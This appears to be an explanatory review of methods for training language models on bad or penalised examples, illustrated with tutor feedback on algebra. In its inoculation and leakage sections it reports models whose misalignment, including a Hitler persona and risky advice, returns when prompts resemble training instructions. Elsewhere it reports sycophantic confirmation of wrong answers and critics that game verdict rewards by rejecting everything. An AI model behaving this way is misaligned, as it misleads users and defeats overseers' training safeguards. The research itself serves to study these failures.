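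Wrong work in the context can mislead a capable model too. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies this in on-policy distillation, a method in which a small student model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher scores every token. The score is

log (teacher's probability for the token) − log (student's probability for the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the score is about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is about −1.39, and training makes the token less likely.

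The method assumes that the teacher can correctly continue whatever the student has written. To test this, the researchers cut the student's wrong solutions at several points and asked the teacher to finish them. On problems the teacher could usually solve, it reached the right answer 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from near the end of a wrong solution. Half of its failures at that late point ended in the same wrong answer as the student's. The teacher finished at least 93% of the student's correct solutions correctly, so the length of the text doesn't explain the drop.

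The teacher could still find the errors when asked to look for them. Another model judged that 73% to 81% of the errors the teacher pointed out were real, and this share stayed about the same on solutions the teacher could rarely finish. Continuing a solution and criticising it seem to be partly separate abilities.

The proposed method, CriticOPD, uses the second ability to repair the first:

1. The teacher reads a wrong solution and the reference answer, and lists the errors with short fixes.
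2. The student keeps its solution up to the end of the paragraph with the last error, reads the critique, and writes the rest again.
3. The teacher scores the new ending with the critique in view.
4. The student trains on the new ending without seeing the critique.

The wrong part of the solution stays in the student's context but has a weight of 0 in training. The teacher uses the critique as context for its scores, and the student never trains to write it.

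Suppose the student has written 3x+2 = 15. It could continue with 3x = 13, or it could go back to the bracket and correct the mistake. Across 132 such points in real solutions, corrections scored only 0.24 per token higher than continuations of the error when the teacher's context did not include the critique. With the critique included, the gap was 1.47, so training pushed much harder towards the correction.

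Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.7 on six maths tests when trained with CriticOPD, compared with 50.1 with ordinary on-policy distillation. A smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 38.9, compared with 34.8. The best competing method, which lets the teacher take over part of the solution, came within one point of CriticOPD for both students.

Another experiment changed only the feedback. It used one training run per version, so differences of less than about half a point mean little.

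| Feedback on the wrong solution | Average score of Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|
| Critique and reference answer | 54.6 |
| Critique only | 53.7 |
| Generic message | 53.1 |
| Reference answer only | 48.7 |

Most of the gain didn't depend on the critique's content. A generic message brought the score three points above ordinary distillation, and the specific critique with the reference answer added another point and a half. The reference answer by itself did harm, probably because the student wrote endings that jumped to the right answer without correcting the reasoning. Those endings were targets, so the student practised jumping to answers. A feedback model could learn the same habit from critiques whose writers knew the verdict and had to invent a reason for it.

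The trained student got slightly better at recovering from its own mistakes. When it continued from wrong partial solutions to new problems, it succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often than a student trained with ordinary distillation. The two students did equally well when continuing from correct partial solutions.

Some of the teacher's critiques were almost certainly false. In the earlier test, about a quarter of the errors it pointed out weren't real. It had no reference answer in that test, and it was probably more accurate when it had one. CriticOPD improved the students anyway. A more accurate critic might have helped them more, but the experiments don't include one.

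## Is it safe to train on bad examples if they are labelled as bad?

Labelling bad examples makes a model less likely to write bad text in ordinary use, but the model still learns to write it. In tests in 2026, prompts that merely resembled the label could make the model produce such text. In label-conditioned training, the basic method, the developer puts a marker such as "good" or "bad" before each example, trains the model on all of them, and then gives the finished model only the "good" marker.

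### How a label changes what the model learns

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model the probability of each comment given the student's work, p(text | input). Label-conditioned training teaches it the probability given both the work and a label, p(text | input, label). Suppose again that tutors wrongly blame the division in 60 of 100 comments on the bracket slip and are right in the other 40. An ordinary model learns to make the false comment 60% of the time. If the developer labels every comment correctly, a label-conditioned model learns to make the false comment always after "bad" and never after "good".

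Mistakes in labelling weaken this separation. Suppose the developer's checker misses 12 of the 60 false comments and labels them "good". The model is then trained on 52 comments labelled "good", of which 12 are false, so it makes the false comment 23% of the time when given the label "good". Filtering with the same checker would keep the same 52 comments and give the same rate. Labelling works better than filtering only if the model learns something useful from the 48 comments labelled "bad", such as how to read algebra.

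Leaving out the label in use is worse. A model that has also learned how common each label is will average over the two:

p(text | input) = p(good | input) × p(text | input, good) + p(bad | input) × p(text | input, bad)

For the false comment this comes to 0.52 × 0.23 + 0.48 × 1, or 60%, the same as with no labels at all.

Even when every label is right, a model may write poor feedback on hard problems. If nearly all the training comments on one kind of hard problem are bad, the model has few good ones to learn from and must generalize from good comments on easier problems.

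### Early methods: tokens, sequences and suffixes

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels from the start of pre-training. They scored each sentence or line of code automatically and put a special "good" or "bad" token before it. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens. Text the models wrote after the "good" token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from ordinarily trained models. The same classifier assigned the labels and scored the results, so the true improvement may be smaller.

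Filtering came first or second on all three of the researchers' tasks, and beat labelling at making models follow Python's style guide. But on two of the tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did, as measured by how far the models' predictions moved from those of a much larger model.

Labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents. Sentence labels could suit critiques that give the right verdict in one sentence and a false reason in the next.

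The models learned to predict the labels along with the text, so they could write "bad" themselves and then continue with bad text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes preventing this by setting the probability of the "bad" token to zero whenever the model writes. The models could still produce bad text without the token. When Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would provoke such text, the replies kept getting worse through all ten rounds, though they were still up to ten times less toxic than an ordinary model's.

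In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024) put a bad and a good output in the same training sequence and label each in ordinary words. For the algebra example, a sequence might be "Bad: You divided 13 by 3 wrongly. Good: The 3 must also multiply the 2." The model is trained to predict both outputs, but not the labels. After training, the developer prompts it with "Good".

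The two outputs in a pair are often similar, so a model could lower its loss by copying one into the other. Liu and colleagues discouraged this by randomly hiding up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. Human judges then compared the resulting model's summaries with those of a model trained on separately labelled examples. They preferred the first model's summaries in 42.3% of comparisons and the second's in 29.6%, and the rest were ties. Training on both outputs together therefore seems to help, at least with summaries.

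*Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) put the label in the instruction. The researchers collected GPT-3.5's attempts to solve maths problems with a calculator. To the instruction for each attempt, they added a request for a solution that "correctly" or "incorrectly" answers the question, depending on whether the final answer was right. They trained Llama 2 models on these attempts, then asked the models only for correct solutions. The table gives average scores on four maths tests.

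| Model and number of successful attempts | Successes only | Failures added without labels | Failures added with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

In the first row, most of the gain came from adding the failures, and the labels contributed only about one point. The smaller model had so few successes to train on that it learned something even from wrong solutions, probably how to use the calculator and set out its steps. With the larger model and 5,000 successes, adding unlabelled failures made results worse, and labelling them turned the loss into a gain of half a point.

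The quality of bad examples matters even when they are labelled. When Wang and colleagues took 10,000 failed attempts from a weak Llama model instead of GPT-3.5, the 7B model's score fell from 64.2 to 58.0. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a related finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. A false comment that carefully misreads the algebra might therefore be a more useful labelled example than "Missing steps".

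Labelling by final answer also gives the "correctly" label to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, the same weakness Kawabata and Sugawara found in verifier training.

### Training the model to write the label

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, made the label the target and left the bad text as context. Their models learn to write a special "red flag" token when their own answer turns harmful. The loss has three parts:

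- The first raises the probability of the flag at points in a harmful answer.
- The second keeps the text after the flag close to what the original model would have written.
- The third keeps harmless answers close to the original model's.

None of these makes harmful text more likely, so the method avoids the main danger of labelling, but it doesn't make harmful text less likely either. The service running the model has to check the flag's probability and withhold the answer if it exceeds a threshold. For two of the three small models tested, the threshold was only 0.001.

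A tutor model could flag its own insults this way. Flagging a false comment is harder, because the model would have to notice that the division it just blamed is correct. It may sometimes manage this, because the teacher in the CriticOPD experiments could find errors that it had failed to correct when continuing a solution.

### Inoculation prompting

In 2025 two teams independently proposed inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is used. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals.

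Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model gives the false comment about division a probability of 10%, and an instruction to blame the wrong step raises this to 90%. The loss on that comment falls from 2.30 to 0.11 before any training. Training then puts little pressure on the model to blame the division more often in general.

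Several results fit this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the fault had little effect. After they taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases they could measure.

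One instruction can cover a whole dataset, so the developer needs to know what is wrong with the data but not which examples are bad. This is an advantage over filtering. Adding the instruction to clean data did not significantly harm performance on the trained tasks, but it made one model worse at following other instructions.

The instruction has to describe the specific fault in the examples. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction greatly reduced the models' misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, but they still wrote insecure code. A feedback model trained with a similarly vague instruction might be polite and honest in conversation but still blame the division in its feedback.

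### The closest tests to writing feedback

None of these studies trained a model on both true and false critiques, labelled as such, and then checked whether the critiques it wrote under the "good" label were true. In the closest test, by Wichers and colleagues, a small model, Gemma 2B, responds to a user who proposes the largest number that divides two others, such as 32 for 192 and 160. The training replies praise the user and confirm the answer before working it out.

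In an experiment by Wichers and colleagues, the user was right in every training example, so the model also learned to confirm wrong answers. A tutor model trained on mostly approving comments might do the same. When they added the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training and left it out afterwards, the model confirmed fewer wrong answers. Most of the instructions that worked made the model slightly less accurate at solving the problems itself.

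Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less but didn't stop it from confirming wrong answers. Because small differences in wording matter, a developer would have to test several versions.

The training replies in this experiment were true, and the problem was a lack of examples of wrong answers. A developer could add some, just as Petukhova and colleagues added examples of correct work when their tutor needed them. Wichers and colleagues also measured only whether the model confirmed wrong answers, not whether its explanations were true.

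In another test, closer to unkind feedback, they trained a model on 24,000 toxic but persuasive replies from a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. Four of five instructions asking for a mean or harassing reply made the finished model's replies less toxic than the standard comparison method did. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", didn't work, perhaps because the model had little information about what such a reply looks like.

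### Can the bad text leak out?

A model trained to write false comments under a "bad" label may write them again if someone uses that label or imitates it. The counterargument is that the label keeps false comments separate from the model's normal behaviour, and developers can make sure it never appears in use. Some results support this. When Wichers and colleagues asked their models outright for the bad behaviour, inoculation had made only two of six more willing to comply.

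Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found much more leakage. One of their datasets contains confident wrong answers to trivia questions, so it is closer to false feedback than most. They trained GPT-4.1 on it with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and behave well otherwise, then asked unrelated questions meant to reveal harmful attitudes. When they included the training instruction with these questions, 21.6% of the answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned if another model had written the training data. If GPT-4.1 had written the data itself, 11.6% were, and instructions with a similar or opposite meaning had no effect.

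In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one. Of the other nine, four never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, and three did so at most 1% of the time. With the instruction, the rate was nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the model, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back.

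With a different inoculation instruction, the bad behaviour appeared only when the test prompt closely resembled the instruction, so it's hard to predict which prompts will trigger it. This matters for feedback because people often use words like "bad", "wrong" and "mistake" when discussing someone's work. A student who writes "I think my last step is bad" could come close to the wording of a label.

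Training on reasoning as well as answers may reduce leakage. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's wrong trivia answers and then tested with the training instruction restored, it gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time. Including the other model's reasoning in the training data lowered this to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user asked for one. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who report that Anthropic has begun using inoculation in training Claude and that it reduced broad misbehaviour by 75–90% in experiments. Those experiments tested models without the training instruction, so they don't rule out this kind of leakage.

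A label with no ordinary meaning might seem safer. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when the token is present. They then trained the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the prompt. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved without the token.

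| Prompt in use | Risky advice | Misbehaviour on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |
| Plain prompt, model without the special token or documents | 49% | 41% |

The ordinary word "quarantine" undid nearly all the protection, even without the special token. Blocking a label token, as Korbak and colleagues did, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model won't show the behaviour. The method also didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and using six times as many explanatory documents made the 120-billion-parameter model misbehave more. Ordinary inoculation prompting led to less risky advice than this method and did about as well on the other tests.

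The risky-advice column is more relevant to a feedback model because it measures behaviour on the kind of input the model trained on, and all of a tutor model's input is of that kind. Even with the plain prompt, about a fifth of O'Brien and colleagues' test questions on these subjects still got risky advice.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible repair. The developer collects the good answers that the inoculated model gives without the instruction, then trains the model to give the same answers when the instruction is present. This directly covers only the instructions used in the extra training, and the Hitler experiment suggests that a developer would struggle to list all the others that could also bring out the bad behaviour.

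## Can a model be trained against flawed feedback?

Developers can train a model to be less likely to write flawed feedback, and models trained this way have written more accurate feedback in several tests. But making a bad comment less likely doesn't determine what the model writes instead. It may write a better comment, write a vague one or make a different mistake.

The three main methods are to penalise bad text by itself, train on pairs of good and bad text, or use reinforcement learning with a low or negative reward for bad text.

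### Penalising bad text by itself

Unlikelihood training, which dates from 2020, gives each token of the bad text the loss

−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives that token. (SLUNG's penalty for risky tokens uses the same expression.) The loss is 0.22 when p is 0.2 and 2.30 when p is 0.9, so training reduces it by lowering p.

Where the lost probability goes depends on how the model calculates its probabilities. It first gives every possible token v a score z(v), called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

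p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

The table shows one training step in a simplified example, where each of three comments on the student's algebra counts as a single token and the false one has a weight of −1. The step lowers the false comment's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability, and raises each other comment's logit in proportion to that other comment's probability.

| Comment | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
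|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.50 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| Vague | 0.30 | +0.3 | 0.31 |
| False | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.07 |

The sound comment gets most of the lost probability because it was already the likeliest alternative. The vague comment also becomes slightly more likely, even though nobody marked it as good.

The penalty works badly when the most likely alternative is also false. Suppose the model has a 0.6 probability of writing that the error is in the division, 0.3 of writing that a minus sign was lost when none was, and 0.1 of correctly writing that the error is in the bracket. One training step against the division comment leaves the two false comments at 0.44 each and raises the correct one only to 0.12. The developer would then have to penalise the minus-sign comment as well.

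Unlikelihood training changes the logits in the same proportions as the plain penalty, but by different amounts. If the false comment has a probability of 0.9, unlikelihood training lowers its logit by 0.9, while the plain penalty lowers it by only 0.1. At a probability of 0.001, unlikelihood training lowers the logit by 0.001 and the plain penalty lowers it by 0.999. The plain penalty therefore keeps making large changes even when the model has almost stopped writing the comment, which can make training unstable.

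Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, compare each bad token with one alternative instead of with the whole vocabulary. They draw the alternative at random from the model's own top predictions, in proportion to their probabilities, and use the loss

log(1 + exp(z(bad) − z(alternative)))

This lowers the bad token's logit and raises the alternative's. In the three-comment example, the alternative is the sound comment 62.5% of the time and the vague one 37.5% of the time, so it also promotes vague feedback. The method relies on the model's top predictions usually being acceptable.

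Adolphs and colleagues also trained on good text in the ordinary way. They then had the model write new replies, used a classifier to label them good or bad, and trained again on the larger set. One round of training beat most of the other methods they tried on tests of toxic replies, contradictions and open-ended conversation, and a second round improved the results further.

### Training on pairs of good and bad feedback

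Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

Here π is an output's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss falls when the good output gains probability relative to the bad one.

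The loss depends only on the gap between the good and bad outputs, so it can fall while the good output becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of a sound comment from 0.5 to 0.4 and that of a false one from 0.2 to 0.02. With β at 0.5, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.30, but the probability of a vague comment rises from 0.3 to 0.58, so the model now usually writes the vague comment.

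*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this failure likelihood displacement and finds that it can happen even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. The displacement is harmless if the probability moves to outputs that are just as good, such as paraphrases, but in the worst cases it moves to outputs that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both good and bad outputs fell dramatically on test data as well as training data, and identified similarity between the two outputs as an important cause. For example, the comments "Your mistake is in the first step, so check it again" and "Your mistake is in the last step, so check it again" differ by one word, and the model's hidden states after that word are probably very similar. Training that makes "so check it again" less likely in the false comment can therefore make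 it less likely in the true one. This is a problem for feedback because a single word often separates a true comment from a false one.

DPO also raises the probability of good outputs only up to a point. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a training step raises an output's probability only if the output wins its comparisons more often than the model's current probabilities imply. During training, a developer should track the probability of sound comments as well as the loss, and read what the model writes.

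### Preference training on feedback to students

Despite these problems, DPO has worked fairly well on feedback to students. *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 1,418 multiple-choice maths questions for middle-school students. Each question had three wrong answers, with a teacher's comment on each.

The training data also included comments written by models. GPT-4 checked whether each comment met five standards: it was correct, didn't reveal the correct answer, made a useful suggestion, identified the student's error and sounded encouraging. A comment's score was the share of standards it met, but a comment with any false statement got zero. For example, "The 3 must also multiply the 2, so x = 3" would probably score 0.6, because it gives away the answer and isn't encouraging. "You divided 13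 by 3 wrongly" would score 0 however kindly it was worded, because it is false. Any two comments on the same student answer became a preference pair if their scores differed.

They also made false comments by pairing a teacher's comment with the wrong student. A comment on division might be right for a student who wrote that 13/3 is 4, but false for the student who made the bracket mistake. Nobody has to judge these pairs, because a comment written for one mistake rarely suits another.

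The table shows GPT-4's ratings of comments by Llama 2 7B after different kinds of training.

| Who wrote the comments | Correct | Identifies the error | Makes a suggestion | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no extra training | 63% | 43% | 74% | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on teachers' comments | 65% | 68% | 49% | 0.49 |
| Then trained with DPO on scored pairs | 70% | 82% | 95% | 0.65 |
| The same, plus mismatched comments | 77% | 86% | 95% | 0.71 |
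| Teachers | 91% | 82% | 67% | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning on good comments barely improved accuracy, while training against bad ones improved it by 12 points. The mismatched comments account for more than half of that gain, although they also added to the number of training pairs. The best model still made a false statement in nearly a quarter of its comments. GPT-4 supplied both the preferences and the final ratings, so the gains may partly reflect what it tends to rate highly. Scarlatos and colleagues also found that it sometimes failed to flag comments that misdescribed the student's error.

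Preferences can also come from teachers as they work. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, collected them in a university probability course with about 300 students. Teaching assistants saw two model-written comments on each answer and could choose one, edit one or write their own. Each training pair contained the comment they used, as the better example, and a suggestion they didn't use, as the worse one. After each assignment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,400 new pairs.

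In a blind test, ten current and former course staff preferred this model's comments 56.8% of the time, preferred GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time, and rejected both 3% of the time. In the course itself, the teaching assistants still wrote their own comments for about 50% to 70% of answers.

These preferences don't reliably show which comments are correct. When an assistant wrote a new comment, both suggestions counted as bad examples, even if they were accurate and the assistant only disliked the wording. The trained model also didn't have to find the student's errors, because GPT-4o did that first and put its observations in the prompt. Woodrow and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the comments for correctness, and it scored their model's comments at 93%, its own at 86% and the teaching staff's at 85%. Either the staff made many mistakes or GPT-4o judges correctness unreliably. The study didn't measure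 whether students learned more.

### Penalising critiques that don't help

Reinforcement learning lets developers penalise a model's own critiques as it writes them. The basic loss for a sampled critique is

−A log p(critique)

where A is usually the critique's reward minus its group's average, as in *EnGRICH*, so below-average critiques become less likely. The hard part is choosing a reward that is low for false critiques and high for sound ones.

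Three papers from 2025 base the reward partly or wholly on refinements: *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues), which describes RCO; *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues); and *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues).

| Method | What earns a reward | What counts as a bad critique |
|---|---|---|
| RCO | The share of refinements that a judge model prefers to the original answer | One whose refinements win less often than those from other critiques |
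| RefCritic | A right verdict, plus the share of refinements that are right when the critique correctly rejects an answer | One with a wrong verdict, or a right verdict and failed refinements |
| Critique-RL | First a right verdict, then mainly a right refinement | First one with a wrong verdict, then mainly one with a failed refinement |

RCO uses four critiques of each answer and five refinements for each critique. Its loss is a squared error that pulls each critique's probability towards a target based on that critique's reward. Suppose there are only two critiques, and their refinements beat the original answer 90% and 30% of the time. With the method's strength setting at 1, the targets make the first critique 29% more likely than before training and the second 29% less likely.

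For comparison, Yu and colleagues had the same judge model compare critiques without looking at refinements, and trained on its preferences with DPO. The table shows how often five answering models got problems right after revision. In the first case, the models revised their answers without a critique, and in the others Llama 3 8B was the critic.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K (easier maths) |
|---|---|---|
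| None | 22.9% | 54.4% |
| Untrained | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| DPO on directly judged critiques | 21.9% | 60.8% |
| RCO | 32.3% | 71.0% |

On MATH, using the critic trained on direct judgments gave worse results than using no critic, probably because the judge rewarded critiques that looked good. People who compared the two trained critics preferred RCO's critiques by 38% to 29.5%, and preferred the resulting refinements by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%. They found the other critic's comments thorough but often vague, and sometimes false.

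The two methods also use different losses, so the refinements may not explain the whole difference. RCO still beat direct judging when it used only two critiques and one refinement of each, which suggests its advantage doesn't depend on having much more data. But RCO has no separate penalty for false claims, so a false critique can still get a high reward on tasks where almost any second attempt is an improvement.

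RefCritic does check the verdict, and it shows why that isn't enough by itself. Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. On AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, its verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But its critiques raised the share of problems solved only from 14.4% to 15.0%, and the model often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning. (The verdict accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. If the test used an unselected sample of answers, a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 86%.)

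The reinforcement-learning stage can then give different rewards to critiques with the same verdict. A critique gets 1 for a right verdict. If it rejects a wrong answer, it also gets the fraction of eight refinements that are right. Suppose seven of eight refinements succeed after a critique that names the bracket, and one of eight after a critique that falsely blames the division. The rewards are 1.875 and 1.125. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average is 1.5, so the false critique gets a negative weight even though its verdict is right. When the work is correct, though, the method can't distinguish good reasons for approving it from bad ones.

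Tang and colleagues tested how much the refinement reward adds. The table gives the share of problems solved after one critique and revision.

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more training with verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or more training with both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

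The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the refinement reward adds 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of the improvement came from the verdict reward. The finished critic was also better at finding the step where a solution goes wrong, scoring 68.0 out of 100 against the untrained model's 49.7. This score comes closer than the refinement results to testing whether a critique is true.

Xi and colleagues found the opposite problem when they used refinement rewards without a verdict reward. When the critic earned a point whenever the final answer was right, it became too cautious and encouraged the answering model to leave its answer unchanged. When it earned 1 point for a corrected answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one, it became too aggressive, which put right answers at greater risk. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse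 at judging the other.

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic on verdicts first. In the second stage, it rewards the critic for correct refinements, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and discourages the critic from moving far from the first-stage model. The table shows the effect of leaving out parts of the method with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH. Without a critic, the answering model solved 36.9% of the problems.

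| Training of the critic | Problems solved after revision | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both, but with no protection for verdicts in the second stage | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Verdict rewards and verdict filters share the weakness that a critic can do well by rejecting everything if most of the training solutions are wrong. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on unbalanced data easily led to this behaviour. They fixed it by using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

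### Learning from wrong answers alone

Reinforcement learning usually rewards good outputs as well as penalising bad ones, so it's hard to tell which has more effect. To separate the two, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had models write eight solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems. They then trained some models only to make their wrong solutions less likely and others only to make their right ones more likely.

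Training on wrong solutions alone worked about as well as standard methods that use both right and wrong ones. After training on only wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after standard training. Training on right solutions alone didn't improve this model. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first attempts but made its solutions less varied. With more than eight attempts at each problem, that model was less likely to find a right answer than it had been before training.

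The softmax example explains both results. Penalising a wrong solution spreads its probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are, while rewarding a right one takes probability from every alternative, including other right ones. The penalty also fades in this setting, because the model is penalised less often for a particular mistake once it rarely makes it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows and don't teach it new behaviour, so the method would probably fail with a feedback model that almost never names the bracket. Penalising its other comments would mostly move it from one false comment to another. It would first need some sound critiques as targets. The maths experiments also had a reliable way to identify wrong answers, which developers often don't have for feedback.

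A model trained only on good examples can still make plausible mistakes. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that training on right answers to multiple-choice questions did little to lower the probability of wrong answers that sounded right. The model became much better at identifying these when it was also trained on wrong answers as negative examples. During one phase of training, each wrong example also improved accuracy more than a right example did. This may partly explain why fine-tuning on teachers' comments improved accuracy so little in Scarlatos and colleagues' experiment.

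### Choosing plausible mistakes

If plausible mistakes are the most useful ones to penalise, developers may want to produce them deliberately. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* describes training a separate model to generate them. This model earns the most reward when its final answer is wrong but its solution follows the required format and other models rate it highly. In one example, a reward model scored such a solution at 3.34, slightly above a correct solution (3.21) and far above an ordinary wrong one (−3.13).

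The researchers then used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO pairs. Averaged over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored about two points higher than after reinforcement learning alone. Of the ways they tried to use wrong solutions, only this one improved on reinforcement learning for all three models. A developer could train a model to write convincing false critiques in the same way, but someone would have to check that the critiques were false, because a sound critique used as a rejected response would teach the feedback model to avoid accurate criticism.

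Hiding evidence is another way to get plausible mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, used it to train models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes guess from the wording of a question without really using the image. The method, EVAN, has three steps:

1. Find the parts of an image that matter most to the right answer and black out half of the image, starting with those.
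2. Have the model answer the question from the damaged image, and pick one wrong answer.
3. Penalise that answer as a response to the full image, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

Average scores on nine tests rose by 1.1 to 1.4 points for the three models. The smallest model's average rose from 50.3 to 51.6. It reached only 50.7 when the extra answers came from undamaged images and 50.8 when the researchers blacked out random parts of the images, so most of the small gain seems to depend on hiding the right evidence.

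Liu and colleagues had to limit the penalties in two ways to keep training stable. They filtered out wrong answers that were very unlikely given the full image or longer than all the ordinary answers, and they capped each penalty at the size of the smallest reward or penalty in the ordinary group. When they removed the cap, the model's outputs lost their variety late in training, and when they removed the filter, its answers grew rapidly longer.

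EVAN hasn't been tested on written feedback, but the idea would carry over easily. A developer could hide the line where the student expands the bracket, collect the comments a model writes anyway, then check them against the full work and penalise the false ones. That would target comments that sound right for any piece of algebra.

### Can penalised text come back?

A model may remember text from training even if every update made the text less likely. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this with Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and 2,560 invented passwords. Each password had 16 tokens, drawn from a set of 26. The training had three phases:

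1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to the 2,560 chosen ones after "regular". It saw each chosen password 60 times, always as the bad half of a pair.
3. The model learned to write 95% of the chosen passwords after the word "reverse", while the DPO training continued.

Roger then measured how likely the model was to write the other 5% of passwords after "reverse". The model had never been trained to produce them, but the probability it gave each correct token was on average 13% higher than chance, about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. This makes a whole 16-token password about seven times as likely as chance, but its probability is still far below one in a billion billion.

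The effect appeared consistently over eight runs, but only under narrow conditions. Roger had to freeze half of the network during the second phase, use the two prefixes, and train the model to write more than three quarters of the passwords. Even then, only some of the Pythia models showed the effect. The 13% figure also comes from the point in the third phase when the effect was strongest.

The experiment therefore shows that this kind of leak is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary training. A leak matters most when penalised feedback contains something the model couldn't otherwise know, such as a student's private details or an unpublished security flaw. Someone who can see the model's probabilities might also find such text by looking for unusually unlikely tokens. A false comment about division, by contrast, contains no secret, and the model could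 already have written it before the penalty.

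## Do bad examples help when they are shown in a prompt?

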